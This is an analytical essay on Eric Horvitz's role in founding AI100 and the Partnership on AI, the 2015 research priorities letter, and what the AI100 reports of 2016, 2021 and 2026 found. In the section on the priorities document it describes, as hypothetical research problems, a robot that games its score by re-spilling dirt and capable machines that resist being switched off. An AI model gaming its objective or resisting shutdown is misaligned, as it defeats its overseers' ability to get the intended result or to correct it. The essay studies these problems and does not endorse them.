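# Eric Horvitz and the founding of the One Hundred Year Study on AI and the Partnership on AI

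## Why Horvitz endowed a hundred-year study of AI

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, contributed to three early attempts to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2014 he and his wife, Mary Horvitz, endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, known as AI100, at Stanford University. In early 2015 he took part in an effort to set a research agenda for AI safety, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In 2016 he co-founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by competing technology companies. He contributed most to AI100, since he conceived it, wrote its founding document and helped pay for it.

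Horvitz trained at Stanford in computer science and medicine. *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (The Stanford Daily, 2015) lists a doctorate from 1991 and a medical degree from 1994. In 2014 he was managing director of Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond, Washington. The idea for AI100 came out of his earlier presidency of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the oldest scientific society in the field.

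### The Asilomar panel

In 2008 Horvitz commissioned an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs. AAAI asked them to consider, among other things, the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence. They worked for several months by email and telephone, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

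The panel's members divided into three groups, which studied near-term problems, the pace of progress and the fear of losing control, and law and ethics. In an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described the panel as very optimistic about what AI would do for medicine, transport, education and science. The near-term group wanted more research on privacy and on systems that can explain their reasoning. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims, though the chairs knew of no such case. The law and ethics group asked, among other things, who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw.

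When it considered the long term, the panel reviewed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and most members doubted it. They also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, leaving nobody able to correct or stop systems that acted against human wishes. The group on pace and control suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. It still saw value in research on verifying what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study its likelihood.

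The interim report contains very little argument for this scepticism. The chairs spoke of sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort" but did not give them. The closest they came to an argument was a comparison with the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where molecular biologists met during a moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Genetics had just made a sudden advance, whereas AI, they wrote, had shown "relatively graceful" progress that its own researchers sometimes found disappointing. That is a reason to expect no emergency soon, but it does little to show what would happen if the pace changed.

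The pace did change, and so did opinion. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He reported that five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Horvitz's 2016 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, summarised the panel as having "differences" over the rise of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), whereas the 2009 text described overall scepticism. Both descriptions would fit a sceptical majority with some dissenters, but Horvitz's softer wording came after opinion had shifted.

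### The argument of the framing memo

Horvitz (2014) made his case for a longer study in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence: Reflections and Framing*, usually called the framing memo. His case rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

Horvitz wrote that many of the panel's questions would not be easy to address in a single setting, so he wanted a programme that could return to them over a hundred years. Selman's account supports this reasoning, because without a sequel the 2009 judgement would have stood as the profession's considered view just as many researchers were abandoning it. Whether five years is the right interval is a separate question. Grosz and Stone (2018) recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the organisers had expected several years to shape the project. Within a few months of the launch, AI was entering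 daily life so fast and attracting so much scrutiny that they had to compress the schedule.

AI100 later helped start the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about the field. Russ Altman, the Stanford professor who directs AI100, said in Stanford University's *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017) that the periodic reviews needed "a more continuous set of collected metrics". The Index, now an independent initiative, reached its ninth edition with Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Horvitz had partly foreseen the problem of gaps between regular studies, and his memo, in the copy that Microsoft hosts, lets AI100's overseers call special studies in between.

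The next premise is that a long study benefits from its own records. One of the memo's questions is how well researchers have predicted advances in AI in the past, and nobody can answer that without dated predictions made in comparable terms. Horvitz provided for keeping the records but did not fix a set of questions, and the first report, on life in a North American city in 2030, was hard to repeat. AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), addressed this by introducing twelve standing questions for later panels to answer again. Its preface attributes the idea to Horvitz, who had noted that it takes at least two points to define a line.

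The third report appeared in November 2026 (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) announced a seminar on AI100 that would revisit the 2021 predictions and ask why the field's insiders had underestimated how far they could get by scaling up the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. This is the kind of self-correction Horvitz hoped for, but by then the error was plain to anyone, even without the archive. It also exposes a weakness in the study's design. AI100 presents the insider's view as one of its distinctive strengths, but an archive of insiders' forecasts will preserve whatever mistakes the insiders share.

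Horvitz then argued that a university was the "most stable and nurturing host". In *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (Schaffhauser, 2015), Altman said that nobody can know what AI will mean in fifty years, but that it was "a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around". The bet looks sound so far, with reports in 2016, 2021 and 2026, though twelve years is weak evidence that it will hold for a hundred.

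Besides stability, Horvitz wanted a place with strong departments of law, medicine, philosophy and psychology. But Grosz and Stone conceded that the panel that wrote the first report, recruited in haste, was less diverse in field and geography than they would have liked. AI100 added more scholars from the social sciences and humanities to its oversight group.

The last premise is the most contestable. Horvitz held that useful AI methods already existed in healthcare, education and transport but were not widely used, and that the delay wasted money and led to deaths. Such delays, he wrote, "will likely continue to outweigh concerns that some have voiced" about AI. If D is the harm from delay, C is the harm from losing control of AI, and p is the probability of losing control, his forecast requires D to be greater than p × C, even before counting harms to privacy or employment. Horvitz gave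 reasons to think D is large but did not estimate p or C. If losing control would threaten humanity as a whole, C is so large that even a small p could make p × C greater than D.

A narrower version of the argument holds up better. Software that predicts hospital infections or alerts a distracted driver adds next to nothing to the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, so deploying it quickly need not involve a trade-off. The difficulty comes from treating "AI" as one thing and weighing all its benefits against all its dangers.

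AI has since come into wide use, but this has not settled the question in Horvitz's favour. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, used as a headline the third report's phrase that AI "is not yet paying its way". If the panel is right, slow adoption was at most part of the reason AI fell short of its promised value.

### The eighteen topics, and the place of loss of control

The memo ends with eighteen topics for future panels. Horvitz gave them as one continuous list, but they fall roughly into six groups.

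| Group | Topics in the framing memo |
|---|---|
| Progress and its uses | Technical trends and surprises; key opportunities; delays in bringing AI into use |
| Society and government | Privacy; democracy and freedom; law; ethics; economics |
| Hostile uses | Warfare; criminal uses |
| People and machines | Collaboration; human cognition; psychology; communication and outreach |
| Control of AI systems | Safety and autonomy; loss of control |
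| The nature of minds | Neuroscience; philosophy of mind |

Several entries are specific enough to judge now. In the entry on democracy, Horvitz asked what would happen to freedom of thought once people could optimise a system to change votes by stealth. Seven years later, AI100's second panel counted online bots that manipulate public opinion among the real dangers of AI, according to Brown University's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021).

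Among criminal uses, Horvitz imagined malware that follows a person across devices and services, experiments to improve its skills, and then steals. The 2021 panel instead stressed faked images and video that spread misinformation or ruin a reputation. He was right to expect deliberate abuse, but the form that first attracted attention needed much less sophistication than he had supposed.

Under ethics, he asked whether a machine that sounds human on the telephone should have to disclose that it is automated. He later asked in The Stanford Daily when the law would require this. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires such disclosure for systems that deal directly with people, unless it is obvious that they are automated. A list this broad was bound to touch on some later developments, and its entries are questions, so Horvitz deserves credit more for the topics he chose than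 for his predictions.

Loss of control comes up in four of the eighteen topics, in two ways. Under "safety and autonomy" and "loss of control", Horvitz treated it as a technical problem. He asked whether dangerous outcomes are possible, how they might come about, and what research would make them less likely. He suggested theorem proving and program verification as tools, along with systems that detect when they lack the knowledge to act and then ask a person for help.

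Under psychology and outreach, Horvitz asked what lies behind fears of superintelligence, how films and stories feed them, and whether anxiety might slow or shut down valuable research. He remarked that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Studies might calm people by showing that an outcome is infeasible, he wrote, or might offer guidance on making it less likely. He was himself unconvinced by warnings that machines were about to escape human control, according to a New York Times interview that apicciano reproduced in *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!*.

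The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit devoted to the control of superintelligent machines, observed in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) that two of the eighteen topics amounted to its own field. It added that there was no word on when anyone funded through the programme would study them. Grosz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation for AI researchers, expanded on six of the topics, including safe behaviour in autonomous systems but not loss of control. Loss of control came up mainly as a public anxiety that might hold back useful applications, although one exercise asked participants to think of a costly or catastrophic outcome and ways to make it less likely.

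### The endowment and the machinery

In early 2014, Horvitz took his proposal to John Hennessy, Stanford's president, whom he knew as a fellow computer scientist. Stanford accepted it that June. The public announcement followed in December. Stanford credits Eric and Mary Horvitz with defining and endowing the study but doesn't give a sum. Horvitz wrote in his slides that the endowment would last "as long as Stanford exists".

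Altman has been Faculty Director from the start and handles administration. A Standing Committee with rotating members oversees the individual studies, frames their questions and recruits a Study Panel every five years. Horvitz designed the panel to work for about a year and then publish its assessment and recommendations. The committee is responsible for sharing the findings with governments, companies and researchers, and Stanford keeps a public digital archive of reports and deliberations. AI100 still works this way and is now based at Stanford HAI.

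The arrangement puts two layers between the donors and the text of a report. An endowment also gives donors less influence than a yearly grant would, because nobody has to please them to get the next year's money.

### How far the donor stands from the findings

Horvitz stayed involved after making the gift, sitting on the Standing Committee from 2015 to 2019, according to the preface to the 2021 report. He never chaired it; The Stanford Daily first named him as its leader, then corrected this to Barbara Grosz of Harvard. He was one of seven members when the committee chose the subject of the first report and recruited Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin to lead the panel. The committee drew up the charge for the second report in the summer of 2019, the last year of his term, and the standing questions in it draw partly on his remark. Committee members have more influence over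 what a panel asks than over what it answers, but the committee's role goes beyond the questions. The 2021 panel thanked the committee, which Horvitz had left by then, for comments on "everything from tone to detailed word choices".

There is good evidence that the committee felt free to depart from Horvitz's wishes, or at least from his list of eighteen topics. Grosz's slides label the list the "Donors' Framing Memo", which identifies it as the donors' work. The committee built the first report around city life, which was not on the list, and that choice put warfare, one of the listed topics, out of scope.

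Personal ties are harder to weigh. Altman had studied with Horvitz at Stanford in the late 1980s, according to Future Timeline's *Scientists to begin 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2014). Grosz, Stone and Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, who have each chaired the Standing Committee, all served on the Asilomar panel. So did four of the committee's first seven members, including Horvitz, and five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2016 report. Another of the seventeen, Ece Kamar, worked at Microsoft. By 2021, people who had served on the Asilomar panel held only three of the thirteen committee seats, and only one of them, Craig Boutilier, was among the seventeen people who wrote that year's report.

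This turnover makes it unlikely that the 2016 and 2021 panels largely shared Horvitz's doubts about runaway machines because he was paying for the reports. Almost half of the 2021 panel's members were social scientists and nearly all came from outside the Asilomar group, yet they still set aside the scenario of superintelligent machines taking over the world. A simpler explanation is that most of the experts any committee would have thought to recruit in those years held the same opinion.

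## The Puerto Rico conference and the research priorities letter of 2015

Within weeks of Stanford's announcement of AI100, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI, a non-profit formed in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, took a different approach to steering AI. It wanted a list of research problems that people could start on at once, whatever they thought of the distant future.

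The conference aimed to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The sessions covered economics, the arrival of human-level AI, law and ethics, and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". The institute excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing another person's remarks without permission. The programme therefore gives little evidence of who persuaded whom, though it does list the speakers.

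The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* lists more than 70 conference participants, including Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had just published *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. About ten came from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind.

Horvitz helped to organise the conference but probably did not attend. He was one of eleven members of its scientific organising committee, though FLI does not say what each member did. His name is missing from the participant list, the programme's speakers and panellists, and the caption to the group photograph. The participant list alone is weak evidence because it omits the writer Sam Harris, who is in the photograph. But it includes every committee member except Horvitz and Peter Norvig of Google. Bart Selman, Horvitz's co-chair on the Asilomar panel, attended and spoke in the session on the intelligence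 explosion.

Horvitz signed the open letter that came out of the conference. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists him among the first 70 or so signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists him third among the prominent names, after Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI. The text on that page reports over 8,000 signatures, and the page's counter has since reached 11,251.

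The letter is short and mild. Its signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and would increasingly affect society, and they recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial". They did not mention superintelligence or extinction, or estimate the likelihood of any disaster, so a sceptic could sign without conceding anything.

### The priorities document

The substance was in a longer document attached to the letter. Its authors were Russell, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of FLI. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) thanked Horvitz and seventeen others by name for feedback, and cited a 1987 paper of his on reasoning with limited computing power.

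"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. It illustrated validity with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The same robot can also illustrate the other three.

**Verification** means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). The proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For the robot, φ might be that its sensors detect every stair edge, and ψ that it never drives over one. Such proofs are harder for AI than for ordinary software because designers only partly know the environment. They are even harder when the robot learns, because statistical guarantees for learning systems mostly cover simplified settings and need impractically large samples.

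**Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?"). This can fail if φ is false, say because the sensors miss a glossy black step, or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Suppose the designers ask the robot to pick up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own bin. Cleaning a room that holds D grams of dirt earns a score of D. If the robot then tips b grams back on the floor and collects them again n times, it scores D + nb. A robot that is better at maximising its score therefore spends more time making a mess. The designers should have asked for a clean floor, but no proof would have shown this, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to check ψ.

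**Security** means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. A burglar might watch the house through the robot's camera. He might also alter the robot's map, which could make it drive down the stairs despite a proof that it won't, because the proof's assumptions would no longer be true.

**Control** means that people can still intervene once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). The owner of a vacuum cleaner today can switch it off. Russell and colleagues were concerned about much more capable machines, which would have a reason to avoid being switched off because a robot can't collect dirt while it is off. They called systems without this tendency "corrigible" and suggested looking for ways to design a machine's goals so that it does not resist shutdown or repurposing.

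"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" called for forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and when, studies of policies such as a basic income, and better measures of welfare than GDP per head. It also asked who should be liable when self-driving cars crash. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, it said, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Other questions were whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and whether anyone could define or enforce a ban on them.

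The long-term part applies the same four technical headings to machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues justified starting early by comparing the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. They thought few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of building such machines was negligible, and they recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison is a little loose because the arrival of very capable AI is not itself a disaster. The argument also depends on some chance that things then go wrong and some chance that early research would help.

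Horvitz's earlier work matters most at the end of this part, where Russell and colleagues quote the Asilomar panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, then the questions about loss of control from Horvitz's framing memo. Both texts came from the mainstream of the profession, so they were useful support for studying a subject that many researchers still considered fanciful. Horvitz probably contributed more to the document through this earlier work than through his feedback on the draft.

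### Musk's donation and the first grants

On 15 January, CSER (2015) reported that Musk was giving $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI, most of it for technical work. FLI would run the programme. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that the wide agreement behind the letter had prompted Musk's donation. The letter may well have convinced him that there were respectable researchers to fund, and Horvitz's signature would have helped with that. It can hardly have convinced him of the danger, because he was already worried about AI. There is no sign that Horvitz had any part in awarding the money.

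In July 2015, FLI selected 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million, an average of a little under $200,000 each. Musk's donation covered $6 million of this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 after concluding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's donation for later work.

Several of the funded teams studied how machines could learn what people want by watching them. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI worked on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values, Heather Roff on human control of weapons, and Michael Webb of Stanford on AI's economic effects. Dietterich won a grant to build systems that detect when they are failing to handle something their designers never anticipated. Russell and Francesca Rossi, who had both sat on the conference's organising committee, also won grants,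 an overlap that is hard to avoid in so small a field. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the final review meeting and thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality.

Open Philanthropy called this the first formal request for proposals in the field, and thought much of its value lay in drawing academics in. It also admitted that the research might prove useless. In hindsight, its most telling reservation was that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, now underlies the leading AI systems. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets and long application forms had driven away some strong applicants from leading institutions.

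### How people who disagreed backed the same research

Horvitz disagreed with some signatories about the risk of losing control of AI. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, published in January 2015, contrasted him with two people who signed the letter: Musk, who had called AI humanity's greatest "existential threat", and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned that it could end the human race. In a video marking a prize that AAAI had given him, Horvitz said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

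His reason was that people would be "very proactive" in how they used AI systems. His forecast therefore assumed that somebody would do the safety work. In a post for Microsoft about the same prize, Horvitz wrote that he was optimistic but that there was "much work to be done" before anyone could rely on AI for high-stakes tasks such as driving cars or controlling surgical robots.

He and Dietterich, a fellow signatory, set out the position more fully in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). They judged the risk of losing control "very small and far in the future" but still wanted computer scientists to investigate it. They thought an intelligence explosion was inconsistent with the known limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning, but conceded that nobody had studied the question formally and that machines redesigning themselves might still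 make significant jumps in ability. They added that a system would not need to be very intelligent to be dangerous if people gave it control of weapons or financial markets without proper oversight.

They considered five nearer-term risks more pressing. One was the effect of automation on jobs and wealth. The other four closely match the technical headings of the priorities document, and this overlap largely explains the coalition.

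| Heading | Near-term risk in Dietterich and Horvitz | Long-term problem in Russell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Programming errors, including in systems that learn | Proving things about systems that rewrite themselves |
| Validity | Machines that carry out commands too literally | Giving powerful systems the values people hold |
| Security | Cyberattacks, including tampering with training data | Containing a system that may itself be harmful |
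| Control | Confused handovers between people and machines | Systems that resist being switched off |

Someone worried only about the middle column and someone worried only about the right-hand one could fund many of the same laboratories.

There is also a simple argument from cost. If p and C again stand for the probability and harm of losing control, and research costing K would remove a fraction r of the risk, the research is worth funding when r × p × C is greater than K. With invented figures of $10 trillion for C, 1 per cent for r and $10 million for K, p only has to exceed one in 10,000. Two people whose estimates of p differ a hundredfold can both be above that threshold, and so agree that the research is worth funding. They are less likely to agree as K grows, and may not agree on a proposal to slow AI down, which would cost far more than a few million dollars.

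The two camps also disagreed about the nature of the problem. Dietterich and Horvitz regarded many stories of runaway superintelligence as cases of a badly worded instruction, like telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible. Their remedy was a machine that works out what people mean and asks when it is unsure. A forum post, *(misleading title removed)*, described an early version of the essay as "downplaying AI existential risks". The remedy seems incomplete for the machines in the right-hand column, because asking for guidance helps only if the machine will accept the answer. Whether a very capable system would do so is the open question under "control".

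### Horvitz's view since then

In 2023 Horvitz signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* as Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer, alongside Russell, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The one-sentence statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability, so signing it did not formally contradict his view that the risk was very small. But in 2015 he had ranked loss of control below software bugs and cyberattacks, and that ranking is hard to reconcile with making extinction from AI a global priority. At the least, he had come to think the danger deserved much more attention.

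Horvitz's later remarks have focused more on misuse and regulation. At an AAAI seminar in June 2025, he said he was concerned about the use of AI in misinformation, "inappropriate persuasion" and biological hazards, according to The Guardian's *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*. He argued that guidance and controls can speed the field up. The newspaper first reported that he had warned that Donald Trump's proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states would "hold us back", then corrected the article to say he had made a general case for good regulation. Microsoft, which was reportedly lobbying for the ban, said it wanted federal safety rules for the most advanced models to override state rules. Russell, speaking at the same seminar, asked why anyone would allow the release of a technology whose creators put the chance of human extinction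 at 10 to 30 per cent.

In February 2026 Horvitz spoke at Stanford's business school about AI, healthcare and human flourishing. He called for governance of AI and expected AI to change the "trajectory of human existence", according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). He also thought decades would pass before anyone fully understood its effects on society.

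## What the AI100 reports of 2016, 2021 and 2026 found

Three panels have reported for AI100, about five years apart. The first wrote about a single subject, life in a city. The second and third answered the same twelve questions, so their reports can be compared more closely.

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* | *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* | *AI Goes Mainstream* |
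| Published | 1 September | 16 September | 10 November |
| Chair | Peter Stone, University of Texas at Austin | Michael Littman, Brown University | Michael Wooldridge, University of Oxford |
| Panel | 17 members | 17 members | 12 members |
| Plan | Eight areas of city life | Twelve standing questions, two from workshops | The same twelve questions, two "deep dives" |

### A North American city in 2030

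*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) focused on North American cities, as the Standing Committee had asked. Grosz and Stone recalled that the committee had also considered a general survey of the field and a close study of one technology or application. It chose the city because many AI technologies were likely to come together there in people's daily lives. It limited the study to North America because the panel had too little time to cover cities around the world adequately.

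The panel picked eight areas: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, work, and entertainment. It looked back fifteen years and forward fifteen in each. Members brainstormed online, drafted their sections in one long day at a conference in February 2016, and settled the main messages in July. They deliberately gave little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic.

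The panel's boldest forecast, in AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)*, was that self-driving vehicles would soon be commonplace and that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but people still drive the great majority of cars, and traffic jams persist. The forecast looks unlikely to come true by 2030, the end of the period the panel considered.

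The 2016 report underestimated AI in general. The panel described AI systems as specialised tools, each of which took years of research and "a careful, unique construction". That was accurate at the time, but in 2018 Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI science fiction, arguing that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms. One language model can now write software, tutor a pupil and translate a contract. Wooldridge, quoted by Constantin, said that powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021.

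The employment forecast is harder to assess. The panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, and to create new jobs that were harder to imagine than the ones it would eliminate. Ten years later, Stanford HAI still described the evidence on AI's effects on work as contested.

The panel wanted governments at every level to gain more expertise in AI, and public and private funders to pay for research on its effects on society. It also wanted academics, government experts and journalists with no stake in a system to be able to check its fairness, security and privacy, by reverse engineering if necessary. It warned regulators that badly informed rules that stifled innovation would be "a tragic mistake". Horvitz had made much the same point about delay in his framing memo.

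The report reached people in government quickly. Grosz and Stone credited it with helping to shape workshops sponsored by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In February 2017, Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy.

### The standing questions

The second panel's twelve questions were meant to stay in use after the panel finished its work. Four are about the science: the most important advances, the best open challenges, what researchers have learned about human intelligence, and the prospects for more general AI. Six are about society: public opinion, the duties of governments, the roles of universities and companies, the most promising opportunities, the most pressing dangers, and AI's effect on social and economic relationships. Of the last two, one asks for pictures that illustrate progress, and the other asks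 whether building human ways of thinking into machines works as a long-term engineering strategy.

Stone, who chaired the Standing Committee by 2021, called the answers a "template for future study panels to emulate", according to Brown University. The panel drew on a wider range of fields than the first. Sonenberg and Walsh (2021), who served on the committee and the panel respectively, listed members with backgrounds in law, political science, sociology and economics as well as computing. One of the lawyers, Gillian Hadfield, told ActuIA (2021) that the first report had focused on technical progress and covered risks only briefly. She saw the much greater concern about risk as a key change.

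The panel first listed the danger of "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can fix any problem when it is only a tool. It also listed the use of statistics in criminal justice, disinformation that threatens democracy, and discrimination in medicine. These dangers all came from systems already in use, mostly because people trusted them too much.

Predictive policing can discriminate without anyone intending it, and its results look impartial because a computer produced them. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a year, but police patrol the first more heavily and record 20 there and 10 in the second. A program trained on these records will estimate that the first district has twice as much crime. If police use that estimate to send more patrols there, the next year's records will seem to confirm the mistake.

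The panel described how language models learn grammar, meaning and some facts by finding patterns in huge quantities of text. It noted that several could write news stories, poems and computer code that readers often could not tell from human work, and it listed chatbots among the applications. But it wrote that the models had no deep understanding of what they processed, and that this fundamentally limited their use in many sophisticated applications.

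OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months later, in November 2022. It ran on a descendant of GPT-3, a model the panel had discussed, with extra training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The panel had therefore identified both the main technology and the kind of product. Its mistake was to conclude that a system without deep understanding would be of limited use. The panel had said that the challenge was to find situations where incomplete mastery was still valuable, and there turned out to be far more of them than it had supposed.

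### AI goes mainstream

Wooldridge's panel was smaller and more international. Its members included Peter Norvig and the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved*, named three other members, who work in Germany. The panel summarized its findings in twelve takeaways, which Smith reproduced in full.

The 2026 panel compared AI to the World Wide Web as a disruptive technology. It wrote that AI was already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach, and that it was speeding up scientific research. As evidence of AI's importance to science, the panel cited the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

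The 2026 report found that investment in data centres and chips was propping up parts of the American economy and straining supplies of energy and fresh water. Nvidia, the chip maker, accounted for more than 15 per cent of the gains in US share prices in 2025. The scale and speed of the spending were raising fears of a bubble, and the panel could not find AI's economic effect in national statistics or in companies' returns. It was also concerned that a few American and Chinese developers controlled the most advanced systems.

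Four of the takeaways concern harm. The panel now regarded cybersecurity as a major area of risk, partly because AI systems had found serious flaws in code. Military AI had become "a transformative force in active conflicts". The first panel had left warfare out, though Grosz and Stone wrote that the Standing Committee expected later panels to consider it. Realistic fakes had ended the assumption that a photograph or recording is good evidence. The fourth, on risks that had once seemed like science fiction, is the most relevant to the comparison of severe risk below.

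The panel found that the public had had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI. It also found that governments disagreed on how to govern AI and increasingly treated it as a matter of national security. American voters did have a say on data centres a week before the report came out, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin.

The last two takeaways are about the pace of progress and what drives it. The panel wrote that its report would "be out of date by the time you read it." It admitted that few people had predicted where AI would be in 2026, and expected the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continued.

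### Is scaling running out?

That warning applies most to the first takeaway, which is about scaling, or building AI systems with ever more computing power and data. The panel credited scaling with the main advances since 2021, but thought it was running into limits because new high-quality data was scarce and computing power for the largest models cost too much. It expected developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and "inference-time compute", or letting a model run for longer on each answer.

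The cost is rising because of how scaling works. In pretraining, the most expensive early stage, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts it.

In a standard scaling law, loss L depends on computing power C as

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where E is the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and a and b are positive constants. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in C multiplies the removable part of the loss by about 0.89. Starting from 1.00, it falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71. Each step brings a slightly smaller improvement than the one before and needs ten times the computing power. So even when scaling works exactly as expected, developers pay more and more for each further gain.

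Even so, the limit on computing power looks less firm than the panel implied. Companies had announced data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars in total, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a yearly assessment by an international group of experts. High costs may eventually stop these companies, but had not done so by early 2026. Inference-time compute had also spread widely, so developers were using the new method alongside the old one.

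### Severe risk in the three reports

The 2016 panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to in the near future. In its overview, the panel went further and wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Digital Trends covered the report under the headline *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us*.

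Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who both helped write the 2015 research priorities document, objected at once. gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, reports both objections. Russell agreed that AI was not an imminent threat, but he thought that the panel, by dismissing people with long-term concerns, had implied there was no long-term risk, and he rejected that idea. Tegmark called the remark about superhuman robots controversial and said some AI researchers found it too pessimistic about what AI could achieve.

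The panel's job was to describe city life up to 2030, and Russell did not dispute its view of the near future. But the overview's claim that such machines were not "probably even possible" was not limited to that period, and the overview gave no argument for it. Oren Etzioni, a panel member, said that the "fearmongering is not based on any data", but he had no data showing that such machines were impossible.

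The panel's method made this kind of error more likely. Setting aside extreme views is a sensible way to describe the most probable future, but assessing severe risk means considering improbable futures with terrible results. If all seventeen members had put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent, they could have agreed that it was unlikely and left it out, even though a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe is too high to ignore.

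In 2021 the panel wrote much more about harm but still set aside the idea of a takeover by superintelligent machines. It thought the real dangers were subtler. In 2026 Wooldridge's panel wrote that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". It also said that powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm through cyberattacks, as well as help criminals to do so.

This is a clear reversal. Grosz and Stone had hoped the first report would replace science-fiction ideas with a realistic picture, but ten years later the realistic picture included some of those ideas. The takeaway gives no probabilities, so it does not show how worried the panel was. It also pairs the new risks with existing ethical concerns, which the panel thought needed "ever more attention". Still, the burden of proof has moved, and anyone who wants to dismiss these risks can no longer cite AI100 in support.

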